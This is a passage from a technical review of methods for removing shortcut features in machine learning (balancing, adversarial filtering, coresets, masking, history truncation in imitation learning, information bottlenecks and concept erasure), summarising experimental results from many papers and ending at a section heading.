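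In the review task, Schrouff and colleagues compared joint balancing with balancing the two labels only. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9% but lowered accuracy on the training distribution from 65.8% to 57.4%, a loss they describe as high. The two training-distribution figures are not quite comparable, because each network was measured on its own training distribution, and the marker was still useful in the one where only the labels were balanced. On the shared test data, joint balancing raised accuracy slightly, from 55.8% to 58.3%.

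A follow-up experiment, which penalized networks whose output varied with the marker, gives better evidence that balancing the data can reduce accuracy. With this penalty, networks trained on the original data were more accurate than those trained on balanced data. In balanced data the marker is linked to quality, so a network can avoid the penalty only by discarding some information about quality.

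The second hidden factor in the third task was a green cross in the left or right corner, correlated with both the label and the color. Schrouff and colleagues balanced the color but not the cross, and the network could use the cross instead.

In the last task, the color depended on both the label and Z. One color appeared when both were 0, and the other appeared otherwise. After balancing, the label and Z were independent, but the first color still never occurred with label 1. A network that learns this rule will misclassify every picture that breaks it, which probably explains the score of zero.

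Balancing succeeds if the original data has two properties. First, among examples with the same label, the core features are unrelated to the shortcut. Second, among examples with the same shortcut value, everything in the input other than the core features is unrelated to the label and to the core features. The first digit task has both properties. The review task lacks the first, and the other two digit tasks lack the second, because the cross and the entangled color carry information about the label even when Z is fixed. Balancing can sometimes work without these properties. Designers can rarely check for them directly, because the data doesn't list the core features separately.

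They can still look for signs of the problem. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average accuracy of 83.9%. Schrouff and colleagues then went back to the unbalanced data and penalized outputs that varied with gender among people with the same hair color. A similar penalty had helped in the entangled digit task and hurt in the one with the cross. Here it lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 14.6%, so the researchers suspect that another, unbalanced attribute also predicts hair color.

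### Adding a second hospital

Combining datasets can create a shortcut that neither dataset contains. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four collections, which they treat as four hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3% in another. Knowing an X-ray's source therefore helps predict pneumonia in the combined data, though it doesn't within either collection. The source is also very easy to detect. A network could tell one pair of collections from the other pair with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

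They compared training on one hospital with training on two, and tested every network on both. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though it made the training data more like the test data, which should have helped. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose on the groups where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and fell on the others, as one would expect if the network had started to use the hospital as a shortcut.

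Compton and colleagues then deleted healthy patients from one hospital until the disease was equally common in both. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45, but it beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had not done harm, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26, probably because of the lost data. So a team with two sources should also train on one alone, as a comparison, before deciding to balance them.

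The remaining failures may resemble the entangled digit task, where the two factors are independent overall but still linked given the image. Here those factors would be hospital and disease. Compton and colleagues note that balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), where the hospital was hardest to read from the network's representation, but the difference was small (93% readable compared with 99%).

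### Single words and pairs of words

Language contains thousands of possible shortcuts. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in tasks meant to test understanding, no single word should predict the label. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can follow "not" or be sarcastic.

They also explain why collecting more data does not help. Suppose the people who write the examples start from an unbiased pool but throw out a share r of the negative examples that contain "amazing". The probability that an example with "amazing" is positive is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is one half. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A larger dataset only makes the deviation from one half easier for a statistician or a network to detect.

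The obvious remedy is to balance every word. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show with four training examples why this is too little:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

If each word in a dataset occurs once in a positive example and once in a negative one, no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorize pairs of words, and a model that has learned that "very good" is positive will misread "not very good".

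Balancing the pairs as well can remove the information a model needs to learn the task. In the XOR task, the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, so a model can predict the label only by using both inputs together. To balance the pairs, a designer would have to add each pair again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. The same happens in any text dataset if designers balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest document.

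Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, encountered the first half of this dilemma in a real dataset, SNLI, which contains sentence pairs and is similar to MultiNLI. In its training set, 2,368 examples containing "nobody" have the label "contradiction" and only 13 have any other label. The researchers reweighted the 549,367 training examples to even out the labels for 3,866 words at once. For single words, the average deviation from even labels fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but for a sample of word pairs, the deviation from the overall label mix rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

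Networks trained on the reweighted data still did significantly better on examples where the words pointed to the right label. Networks trained from scratch did too, so earlier training on other text can't be the only cause. The word pairs may not fully explain the result either. Deleting examples might have worked better than reweighting them, as it often does with large networks.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume they are. A dataset balanced to remove this pattern would stop models from learning a sensible default. Gardner and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that a system built only to classify film reviews should use the word "amazing".

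Removing some shortcuts can still be useful. Schwartz and Stanovsky say that partial balancing can improve performance on new data, though they leave open whether there is a good stopping point between too little balancing and too much. The dilemma is much less serious for someone who wants to remove a particular correlation than for someone who wants to remove every simple one.

### Filters and the models that beat them

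With adversarial filtering, designers don't have to name the shortcuts. They train a model on part of a dataset, then remove or change whichever of the remaining examples are easy for it. *SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a scene, introduced the method. A language model wrote many wrong endings for each question, and a group of classifiers repeatedly filtered out the ones that were easy to recognize as wrong.

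A later version called AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, deletes whole examples instead and so works on any existing dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a network on a small sample of the data, set that sample aside, and use the network to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the rest.
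3. Score each example by how often these predictions were right.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, and repeat until few predictable examples remain or the dataset reaches a chosen minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000 and tested the result on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. It has three parts:

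| Training data | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

This is good evidence for partial balancing, because the filtered set beat both a random set of the same size and the full dataset. The result for images was weaker. On a test set of unusual photographs, a network trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the whole dataset.

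Filtering also makes tests harder. After a stricter round of filtering, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, fell from 92.6% to 62.6% on SNLI. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the deleted examples were probably easy without containing a shortcut. A filter based only on predictability can't separate these from examples that do contain one.

Stronger models soon scored well on the filtered datasets. The best early models scored below 60% on SWAG, and then BERT, a larger model, reached 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the scene they were supposed to continue. BERT had mostly learned to recognize machine-written text. They then built a new dataset, using a better language model to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them.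 BERT scored 47.3% on this dataset, and people scored 95.6%. By 2022, according to Schwartz and Stanovsky, a newer model had reached 93% on it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky expect this race to end badly, because a filter built on a fully capable model would delete everything a model can learn from. The later models' high scores don't by themselves show that they used shortcuts, since the models may simply have become better at the task. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) lists recent models whose developers still report HellaSwag scores, and warns that such scores mean little if a model can find the answer without reading the question.

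Recent work suggests that filters work best when their designers know which shortcuts to look for. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) compares AFLite with a filter aimed at six named surface cues in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Each filter left 476 question pairs. A classifier that used only surface cues scored 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after the targeted filter, where 0.5 is chance. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) adapts AFLite to questions about images. On MMMU, a test whose questions do not follow templates, the adapted filter did no better than deleting questions at random.

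### Choosing a small training set

Engineers also delete data to reduce computation, keeping a small subset called a coreset. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects shortcuts in ten datasets. They measured bias as the largest value of P(a | y)/P(a), which is the frequency of a shortcut value a among examples with label y, divided by its frequency in the whole dataset. A bias of 1 means the shortcut and the label are not associated.

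In one dataset of car pictures, a random 10% had a bias of 1.92. Keeping the examples on which a network made the largest errors lowered the bias to 1.54, and keeping those with the smallest errors raised it to 2.0. Selecting pictures by how unusual they were, as scored using a pretrained network, hardly changed the bias.

Less biased training data did not reliably produce a better classifier. When 40% of Waterbirds was used, training on the hardest examples gave 74.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 58.2% for a random choice and 30.2% for the easiest examples. On CelebA the order was reversed, with 38.3% for the hardest examples, 58.9% for a random choice and 79.0% for the easiest. Even choosing equal numbers from each group, as far as the data allowed, did worse than a random choice on three of the ten datasets.

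Very small coresets are the riskiest. When Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only which ones they kept, keeping the hardest examples gave worst-group accuracy no better than keeping random ones, and sometimes worse, even though the bias was the same. The hardest examples include mislabeled and very unusual ones, which teach a network little about the rest of the group.

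### When a group's share makes no difference

A simpler kind of balancing ignores the labels and changes only each subgroup's share of the training data, where a subgroup might be women or patients X-rayed from the side. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied a subgroup's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether the network was trained only on older patients or on none. For pictures of skin lesions, leaving out one of the source collections lowered accuracy on that collection by almost 10%.

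Neither the subgroup's share of the earlier training data nor the network's initial accuracy on it predicted these differences. Alloula and colleagues propose that what matters is how differently the network represents the two subgroups. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If this distance is at most ε among examples with the same label, and engineers retrain only the last layer, then changing the subgroup's share can change accuracy on that subgroup by at most

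2ε + the change in overall accuracy

They illustrated this with a network that sorts red and green digits into odd and even. Its representation hardly separated the colors, and the share of red digits made almost no difference. It did separate digits under 5 from the others, with a distance of 0.17, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply as that group's share of the training data shrank. The bound is loose, since a distance of 0.17 would allow a change of 34 percentage points. Stronger evidence comes from real datasets, where distance and sensitivity to a subgroup's share also rose together, including when the networks were trained from scratch.

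They then used the distances to predict which kinds of balancing would help two large radiology models. As predicted, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the imaging procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 points. These subgroups were not chosen as shortcuts, so the result does not show when balancing removes a shortcut. Engineers can still measure the distances cheaply before they pay for more data from a particular subgroup.

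## What do masking and truncation remove from the input?

Masking hides the shortcut by covering chosen parts of each input, such as pixels, words or columns. Balanced data still contains the shortcut, so a network can keep using it. The effect of masking depends on when engineers apply the mask.

Permanent masking covers the same part of every input, both in training and in use. It is the only kind of masking that guarantees the same output for two inputs that differ only in the covered part, because they become identical once masked.

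In training-only masking, engineers mask part of each input during training but give the model whole inputs afterward. Training no longer rewards the model for using the masked part, but that part can still affect the output later. In a linear classifier, for example, a feature that is zero in every training example has no effect on the loss, so training leaves its weight unchanged. If the model learned the shortcut before the masking began, that weight may be large.

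In random masking, engineers hide the part of the input that contains the shortcut in some training examples, but leave everything visible when the model is used after training. The model then has to learn another way to predict the label, but it doesn't have to use it when the shortcut is visible. In the earlier example, the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in training and a core feature agrees 80% of the time. If engineers hide the shortcut in half of the training examples, the most accurate model follows the shortcut whenever it is visible and the core feature otherwise. After training, the shortcut is always visible, so this model makes the same predictions as one trained without masking. Random masking can still help real networks because they may not learn to switch so completely between the two features.

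### Color fringes

An early case comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a made-up task that needs no human labels. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros cut pairs of neighboring patches out of photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second patch had relative to the first. Recognizing the object makes the task much easier, so they hoped the network would learn to recognize objects.

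"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" trains a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same image. A line or texture that continues from one patch into the next would reveal their relative position, so the paper leaves a gap of half a patch between them and shifts each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. The network still learned to use another cue. Lenses focus different colors slightly differently, and in some cameras the green part of the image comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. This creates green and magenta fringes that depend on where in the image a patch comes from, so a network that detects them can locate both patches without recognizing anything in them.

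Doersch and colleagues tried two remedies, which worked about equally well. One replaces two of the three color channels in each patch, chosen at random, with faint noise. The other removes the difference between green and magenta from every pixel. If a pixel has red, green and blue values (r, g, b), the new pixel is

(r, g, b) − (−r + 2g − b)/6 · (−1, 2, −1)

Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes the gray (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and pure magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes a lighter gray. The fringes fade, but a green leaf and a magenta flower now differ only in brightness.

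To measure how much of the cue was left, they trained a network to predict where in a photograph a single patch came from. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the center. Removing the green–magenta difference raised the error to 0.321, so the network kept about 40% of its advantage over guessing the center. The patches still contained other clues to position, probably including ordinary content such as sky, which is usually at the top.

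A later method removes less. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) separates each image into brightness and color and blurs only the color, which hides the fringes but keeps some of the broader color pattern.

### A lens that looks for shortcuts

These remedies work only if someone notices the cue. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, automated the search by placing a small second network, which they call a lens, in front of the main one. The lens redraws each image, and the main network does its training task on the result. The main network learns to lower the task loss while the lens learns to raise it, subject to a penalty for changing the image:

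lens loss = −(task loss) + λ · (squared difference between old and new pixels)

A larger λ keeps the changes smaller. Because every change is penalized, the lens concentrates on those that make the task much harder. Minderer and colleagues expected these changes to affect the cues that the main network learns first.

They tested this by training a network to predict how far a small photograph had been rotated, after planting a shortcut in the photograph, a tiny arrow that showed the direction. They then trained a simple classifier to use the network's learned features to identify which of ten kinds of object each photograph showed. The classifier was right 17.8% of the time without the lens and 76.8% with it, compared with 81.8% when they had planted no arrow. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with no planted shortcut, the lens improved accuracy by between 1.8 and 3.7 percentage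 points on four training tasks.

The lens cannot distinguish shortcuts from core features. In the rotation task, it hid watermarks but also dogs' eyes and noses, so the final classifier received features from both the altered image and the original. The full method therefore discards nothing, and its benefit comes from making the main network learn additional features. The penalty is also large when the lens removes a cue that is spread over the whole image, such as an overall tint. With SimCLR, a stronger training method published at about the same time, the lens did not improve results on ImageNet, though it did on many other tasks. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) proposed a related approach for classifiers trained on human labels.

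### Hiding what a trained model relied on

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) masked images only during training and used a trained classifier to determine the masks. They first trained the classifier in the ordinary way. For each training image, they then computed a heat map estimating how much each region contributed to the classifier's prediction, and covered the regions that scored more than two standard deviations above that image's average. Finally, they trained the same classifier on the covered images for one pass at a low learning rate. Training for longer made it forget what it had learned before.

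The method needs no group labels, even for choosing settings. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 78.0%, while the best other method without group labels reached 55.0%. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. On a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels and without stray birds in the backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%. Idrissi and colleagues had come close to 86.4% on the original version with ordinary training, using group labels to tune it.

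When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues replaced backgrounds from the object's own class with random ones, an ordinary network's accuracy fell by 14.2 points, from 89.8% to 75.6%. The accuracy of a network trained with MaskTune fell by 12.5 points, from 91.1% to 78.6%. The MaskTune network was more accurate on both sets of images, but it relied on the background almost as much as the ordinary one.

MaskTune covers whatever the first classifier used, whether or not it was a shortcut. If the classifier relied on the bird, the mask hides the bird and the extra training rewards it for using the background. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that a model with more features to draw on should be more robust even if some of them are spurious. They concede that masking may fail when the shortcut is a slight change to every pixel, such as a tint added by one hospital's scanner.

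Recent successors try to choose better regions to mask. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that heat maps like MaskTune's are too diffuse. Their method divides each image into regions and removes them one at a time, each time choosing the region whose removal moves the prediction furthest from the right class toward a chosen wrong one. It fills the removed regions with a mixture of blurred and averaged content, and keeps the altered image for training only if the network still predicts the right class but is less sure of it.

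They trained a classifier on ImageNet using features from CLIP, a pretrained vision model. The method raised the classifier's accuracy from 71.4% to 77.1% on ordinary photographs and from 31.6% to 49.7% on drawings, cartoons and other renditions. The filling mattered more than the choice of regions, since choosing regions the same way without the mixed filling raised accuracy on renditions only to 34.8%. The older kind of heat map raised it only to 31.7%, and lowered accuracy on a smaller dataset. Gains were much smaller for other networks, and none of these tests measured reliance on a particular shortcut.

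People can also mark the regions that matter. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, alternate between two steps. The first trains the network on the labels as usual. The second covers everything outside the marked region and adjusts one added layer so that the features from the whole image resemble those from the marked region alone. After training, the network receives the whole image.

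In one experiment, networks were trained on 100 drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then tested on plain triangles and circles. Networks trained with marked regions were right 81.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for ordinary training. With 1,000 drawings, nine tenths of them from one class, the advantage disappeared (82.5% compared with 83.4%). So the marks seem most useful when data is scarce, at least in simple drawings.

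Earlier methods added a penalty to the loss whenever a heat map showed the network using the wrong region. Tao and Shokri say these methods often did no better than ordinary training, because heat maps can misrepresent what a network uses and because the penalty and the label loss can push the weights in opposite directions. If engineers already know the shortcut, Tao and Shokri recommend removing it from the data.

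### When the mask gives the answer away

Removing a known shortcut can fail if the mask itself predicts the label. In one MaskTune experiment, the task was to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). In training, 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones had a small blue square in the corner. Suppose there are 5,000 of each and someone covers every blue square with a gray one. Then 4,950 of the 5,000 gray squares are on low digits, so a network can use the gray squares exactly as it would have used the blue ones.

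The solution is to cover that corner in every picture, whether or not it contains a square. Permanent masking keeps its guarantee only if the choice of what to cover doesn't depend on the hidden content, because a mask's shape and position can leak information. If two hospitals put their metal tokens in different corners of an X-ray, the position of the patch over each token still identifies the hospital. If engineers cut out a bird to test whether a network uses the background, the hole still shows the bird's outline.

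Masks based on heat maps always depend on the content, because they are placed according to which parts of the input most influenced the first network. This matters less when masks are used only in training, because the inputs have no masks once the network is in use. But a network that learns to use the masks as a cue during the extra training is less likely to learn the core feature. Filling the masked areas with blurred or averaged values, as Chen and colleagues do, makes the edges of a mask harder to detect.

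Even a uniform mask can cover part of the core feature. Suppose the core feature gives the right answer 80% of the time, but the mask hides it in a quarter of the pictures, where the classifier can only guess. Accuracy falls to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%. Discarding the shortcut then helps only if the shortcut agrees with fewer than 72.5% of the labels in use, compared with 80% in the earlier example.

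### Copying the last action

Truncation cuts a sequence off at a chosen point. Engineers can truncate the rewards an agent is trained on or the history it receives as input. A shorter history can help in imitation learning, which trains a policy (the model that chooses the actions) to predict what a recorded expert, such as a human driver, did at each moment.

Suppose the driver's action is the same as in the previous frame 95% of the time. A policy that infers the last action from recent frames and repeats it will be right on 95% of the recorded frames. It will be wrong whenever the driver changes action. When this policy drives, it repeats its own last action, so if it is braking at a red light, it will keep braking after the light turns green. A policy that responds to the traffic light may drive far better, even if it is right on only 90% of the recorded frames.

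de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that receives an image of the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. If engineers cover the dashboard, the policy has to respond to the road. They also cite another team's results from a realistic driving game. Giving a policy the car's past positions made it better at predicting the expert's actions but cut the distance it drove from 269 to 145 and raised the number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5, though the collision counts varied widely.

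One set of experiments displayed the previous action on the screen of simple video games. In Pong, this made the policy better at predicting the expert's actions in recordings it had not trained on, but worse at playing.

Their remedy uses random masking to find a good permanent mask. They train one policy with a random subset of its input features hidden each time, and include the mask in its input. Then they run the policy with different masks and keep the one that gives the most reward. With 30 features there are about a billion possible masks, so they estimate each feature's effect on the reward separately instead of trying them all. On two simple control tasks, a few dozen trial runs brought the policy close to the performance of one that had never received the previous action. Random masking during training alone, with every feature visible afterwards, did much worse and helped in only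 one of three video games.

The search needs either rewards or an expert who can answer questions. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead choose the mask by varying the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert.

### What a shorter history costs

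Engineers can prevent some copying by giving the policy only the current frame, but a single frame often leaves out information the policy needs, such as how fast the car ahead is moving.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured this trade-off on six simulated robots. Velocities were removed from the input, so a policy could estimate speed only by comparing frames. Policies given two frames did copy their previous actions. For a hopping robot, a simple predictor that guessed each action from the previous ones had an error one-eighth as large on the policy's actions as on the expert's. Yet cutting the input to a single frame lowered the average reward on five of the six robots, in one case from 820 to −38. Randomly hiding the earlier frame during training also gave lower rewards than ordinary two-frame training on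 five of the six.

Wen and colleagues' own method removes information about the previous action from the policy's internal representation, except for what that action has in common with the next one. On a walking robot, this raised the reward from 592 with ordinary two-frame training to 1,296. Removing all information about the previous action gave lower rewards on four robots and about the same on the other two, because the next action usually resembles the previous one and the policy needs some of that information to predict it. They had no significant success with image inputs.

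In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used random masking to train a policy that drove a real car for Waymo, a self-driving company. The policy's input was a map-like drawing of the scene that included a trail of the car's past positions. They were concerned that the policy would learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail showed the car already slowing down, so they deleted the trail from half of the training examples. In all 20 scenarios they tried, the final policy stopped when there was a stop sign and kept going when there wasn't.

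This doesn't show how much the deletion contributed, because all five versions that Bansal and colleagues compared used it. Their comparison does confirm that recordings are a poor test of driving ability, because the simplest version predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the final one but drove much worse.

A person's gaze can also determine what to mask. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019) used records of where a human driver looked to choose which parts of a network's activity to drop during training. The trained network drove a simulated car 58.5% further between errors than a network trained with uniform random dropping.

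Hiding the last action from a policy can also lead it to use a proxy, much as networks can recover some patient attributes from heavily degraded medical images. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its last velocity command. When the developers withheld the command, the policy relied instead on the drone's measured velocity, which provides nearly the same information.

### Keeping a long history without the copying

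Copying is still a problem in 2026. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a driving policy that loses nearly 10 percentage points in simulated driving when it receives more information about the car's own state. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot policies built on language models, reports that most of these policies receive only the current time step, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and partly because they contain misleading cues.

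Some tasks require a history of earlier frames. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) built one in which a simulated robot has to put two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. Each lemon becomes invisible once it is in the bowl, so a policy that receives only the current frame can't determine how many it has put in.

In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that newer policies can have the opposite problem to copying. They trained a simple model to predict each action from the previous one, then compared its error on the expert's actions and on the policy's. An older type of policy was more predictable than the expert, as in the earlier studies. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, were much less predictable than the expert, so they were making too little use of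 the past.

Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to predict both past and future actions, which forces the policies to retain that information. When deployed, the policy generates several candidate sequences and picks the one whose past portion best matches the actions it actually took. The method tripled the average success rate of policies with long histories. Later, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) called the benefit of predicting past actions by itself unclear, and Sobol Mark and colleagues found that Torne's method worked only on some tasks.

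Sobol Mark and colleagues think the main difficulty is a lack of variety in the training histories. Expert recordings contain few mistakes, so a policy that makes mistakes soon has a history unlike any it trained on. In one test, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and they trained its policy to count the buttons it had pressed. This made the count more accurate on expert recordings, but in the policy's own attempts, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the policy's success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

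One method discards most of the history and gives the policy only a few key moments from the past. An existing vision-language model picks out these moments by detecting events that the designers have described, such as a button press. If a robot misses the sugar bowl twice before it gets a spoonful into the coffee, the policy receives the same history as if it had succeeded at once. On four tasks with real robots, the success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative. The designers have to decide in advance which events matter, and the policy receives no record of any event they leave out.

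## How do information bottlenecks and concept erasure work?

Someone who masks an input has to decide which part to cover. Engineers can also remove information later, from a network's internal representation. An information bottleneck limits how much information this representation retains, and training determines what is discarded. Concept erasure removes one attribute that the designers have specified.

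### Measuring information in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a representation Z and a label Y, it is

I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z, y) · log₂ [ p(z, y) / (p(z) · p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If Z and Y are independent, every logarithm is zero and so is the total. If Y is a balanced yes-or-no label and Z determines it, the total is 1 bit. In the earlier example, the shortcut agrees with such a label 95% of the time, so it carries 0.71 bits about the label. The core feature agrees 80% of the time and carries 0.28 bits.

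Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. It looks for a representation Z of the input X that maximizes

I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;X)

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalizes all the information the representation retains about the input. β sets the penalty per bit.

Computing these terms exactly is usually infeasible for inputs such as images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced each term with a bound that a network can estimate during training. Their method works as follows:

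1. For each input, an encoder network outputs a mean and a spread for every number in the representation, then draws each number at random from the resulting bell curve. If the curves for two inputs overlap, the rest of the network can't reliably tell those inputs apart.
2. A decoder network predicts the label from the noisy numbers. Better predictions raise a lower bound on I(Z;Y).
3. The designers choose a fixed reference distribution, the prior, which is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
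4. Training penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's bell curve is from the prior. The average penalty is an upper bound on I(Z;X).

The loss on each example is then

−log q(y | z) + β · KL[ p(z | x) ‖ r(z) ]

where q is the decoder's prediction, p is the encoder's bell curve and r is the prior. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), in units of about 1.44 bits. An encoder that outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input pays nothing and passes nothing on. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 costs about 1.2 bits.

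On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method lowered a network's error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. The best results came when the upper bound on I(Z;X) was between 10 and 100 bits. Errors rose steeply once the representation held less than about 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits.

### Why compression keeps the shortcut

Alemi and colleagues point out that their method, an information bottleneck, can identify the irrelevant parts of the input automatically, whereas an earlier method requires the user to specify what to ignore. But information counts as irrelevant to a bottleneck only if it doesn't help predict the training label, and a shortcut does help predict it.

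The table shows this for the 95%/80% example, assuming the input has only these two features. A is the attribute the designers want to remove, here the shortcut. The last column counts only the information about A that remains among examples with the same label.

| Kept in Z | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | I(Z;A) | I(Z;A given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Core feature only | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0 |
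| Both | 0.77 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A representation with room for one bit can hold either the core feature or the shortcut, and the bottleneck objective gives the shortcut a higher score. Of the four options in the table, keeping both features scores best when β is below 0.07, keeping only the shortcut scores best between 0.07 and 0.71, and keeping neither scores best above 0.71. Keeping only the core feature never scores best, because it uses as many bits as the shortcut and predicts the label less well.

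If the core feature predicts the label perfectly, however, as the bird does in Waterbirds, an ideal bottleneck would keep the bird and drop the background, which adds no information about the label. A bottleneck also penalizes memorizing individual examples, which a network that relies on a shortcut must do to fit the examples where the shortcut fails. Compression alone might therefore help, but only if training finds the ideal solution instead of the shortcut that networks tend to learn first. Researchers have also put bottlenecks in reward models, which score other models' outputs, and have combined bottlenecks with a search for features that stay stable across environments.

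### Penalizing a named attribute

The repair is to penalize information about the shortcut instead of information about the whole input:

I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;A)

In the example, keeping only the core feature now scores best when β is between 0.63 and 1.25. Above 1.25, keeping nothing scores best. The core feature agrees with the shortcut 77% of the time because both usually agree with the label, so a high enough penalty removes the core feature too.

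Designers can avoid this by penalizing I(Z;A given Y). The penalty for keeping the core feature is then zero, and keeping only that feature scores best at every β above 1.72. This works because the two features are unrelated among examples with the same label. In the product reviews that Schrouff and colleagues studied, quality and the marker were related even among reviews with the same rating, so this penalty would remove some information about quality.

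Making Z completely independent of A can greatly reduce accuracy. In the 95%/80% example, a classifier whose output is independent of the shortcut can be at most about 54% accurate on the training distribution, while one that uses only the core feature is 80% accurate. For a similar reason, Wen and colleagues' method for simulated robots removed only part of the information about the previous action.

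He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that designers generally have to choose. Suppose that a score s is, on average, unrelated to the attribute among examples with the same label. Then

E[s | A=1] − E[s | A=0] = (P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0)) · (E[s | Y=1] − E[s | Y=0])

where E is an average. The first factor on the right is the association between attribute and label, which is 0.90 in the example. The second is zero only if the score's average is the same for both labels. So if the attribute is associated with the label, a score with any such link to the label must differ on average between the two attribute groups.

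### Training against an adversary

Mutual information with an attribute is as hard to compute as the other terms, so many methods use an adversary, a second network that learns to predict A from Z. The encoder and the classifier train to minimize

task loss − λ · (adversary's loss)

which rewards representations that are useful for the task but from which the adversary predicts A badly. To penalize only information beyond the label, engineers can give the adversary the true label as an extra input.

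Adversarial training often hides an attribute without removing it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2018 experiment by Elazar and Goldberg in which a representation seemed to protect a demographic attribute, but a newly trained classifier with the same architecture as the adversary could often still extract it. The adversary's failure shows only that this network couldn't extract the attribute at that point in its training.

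### Removing directions one at a time

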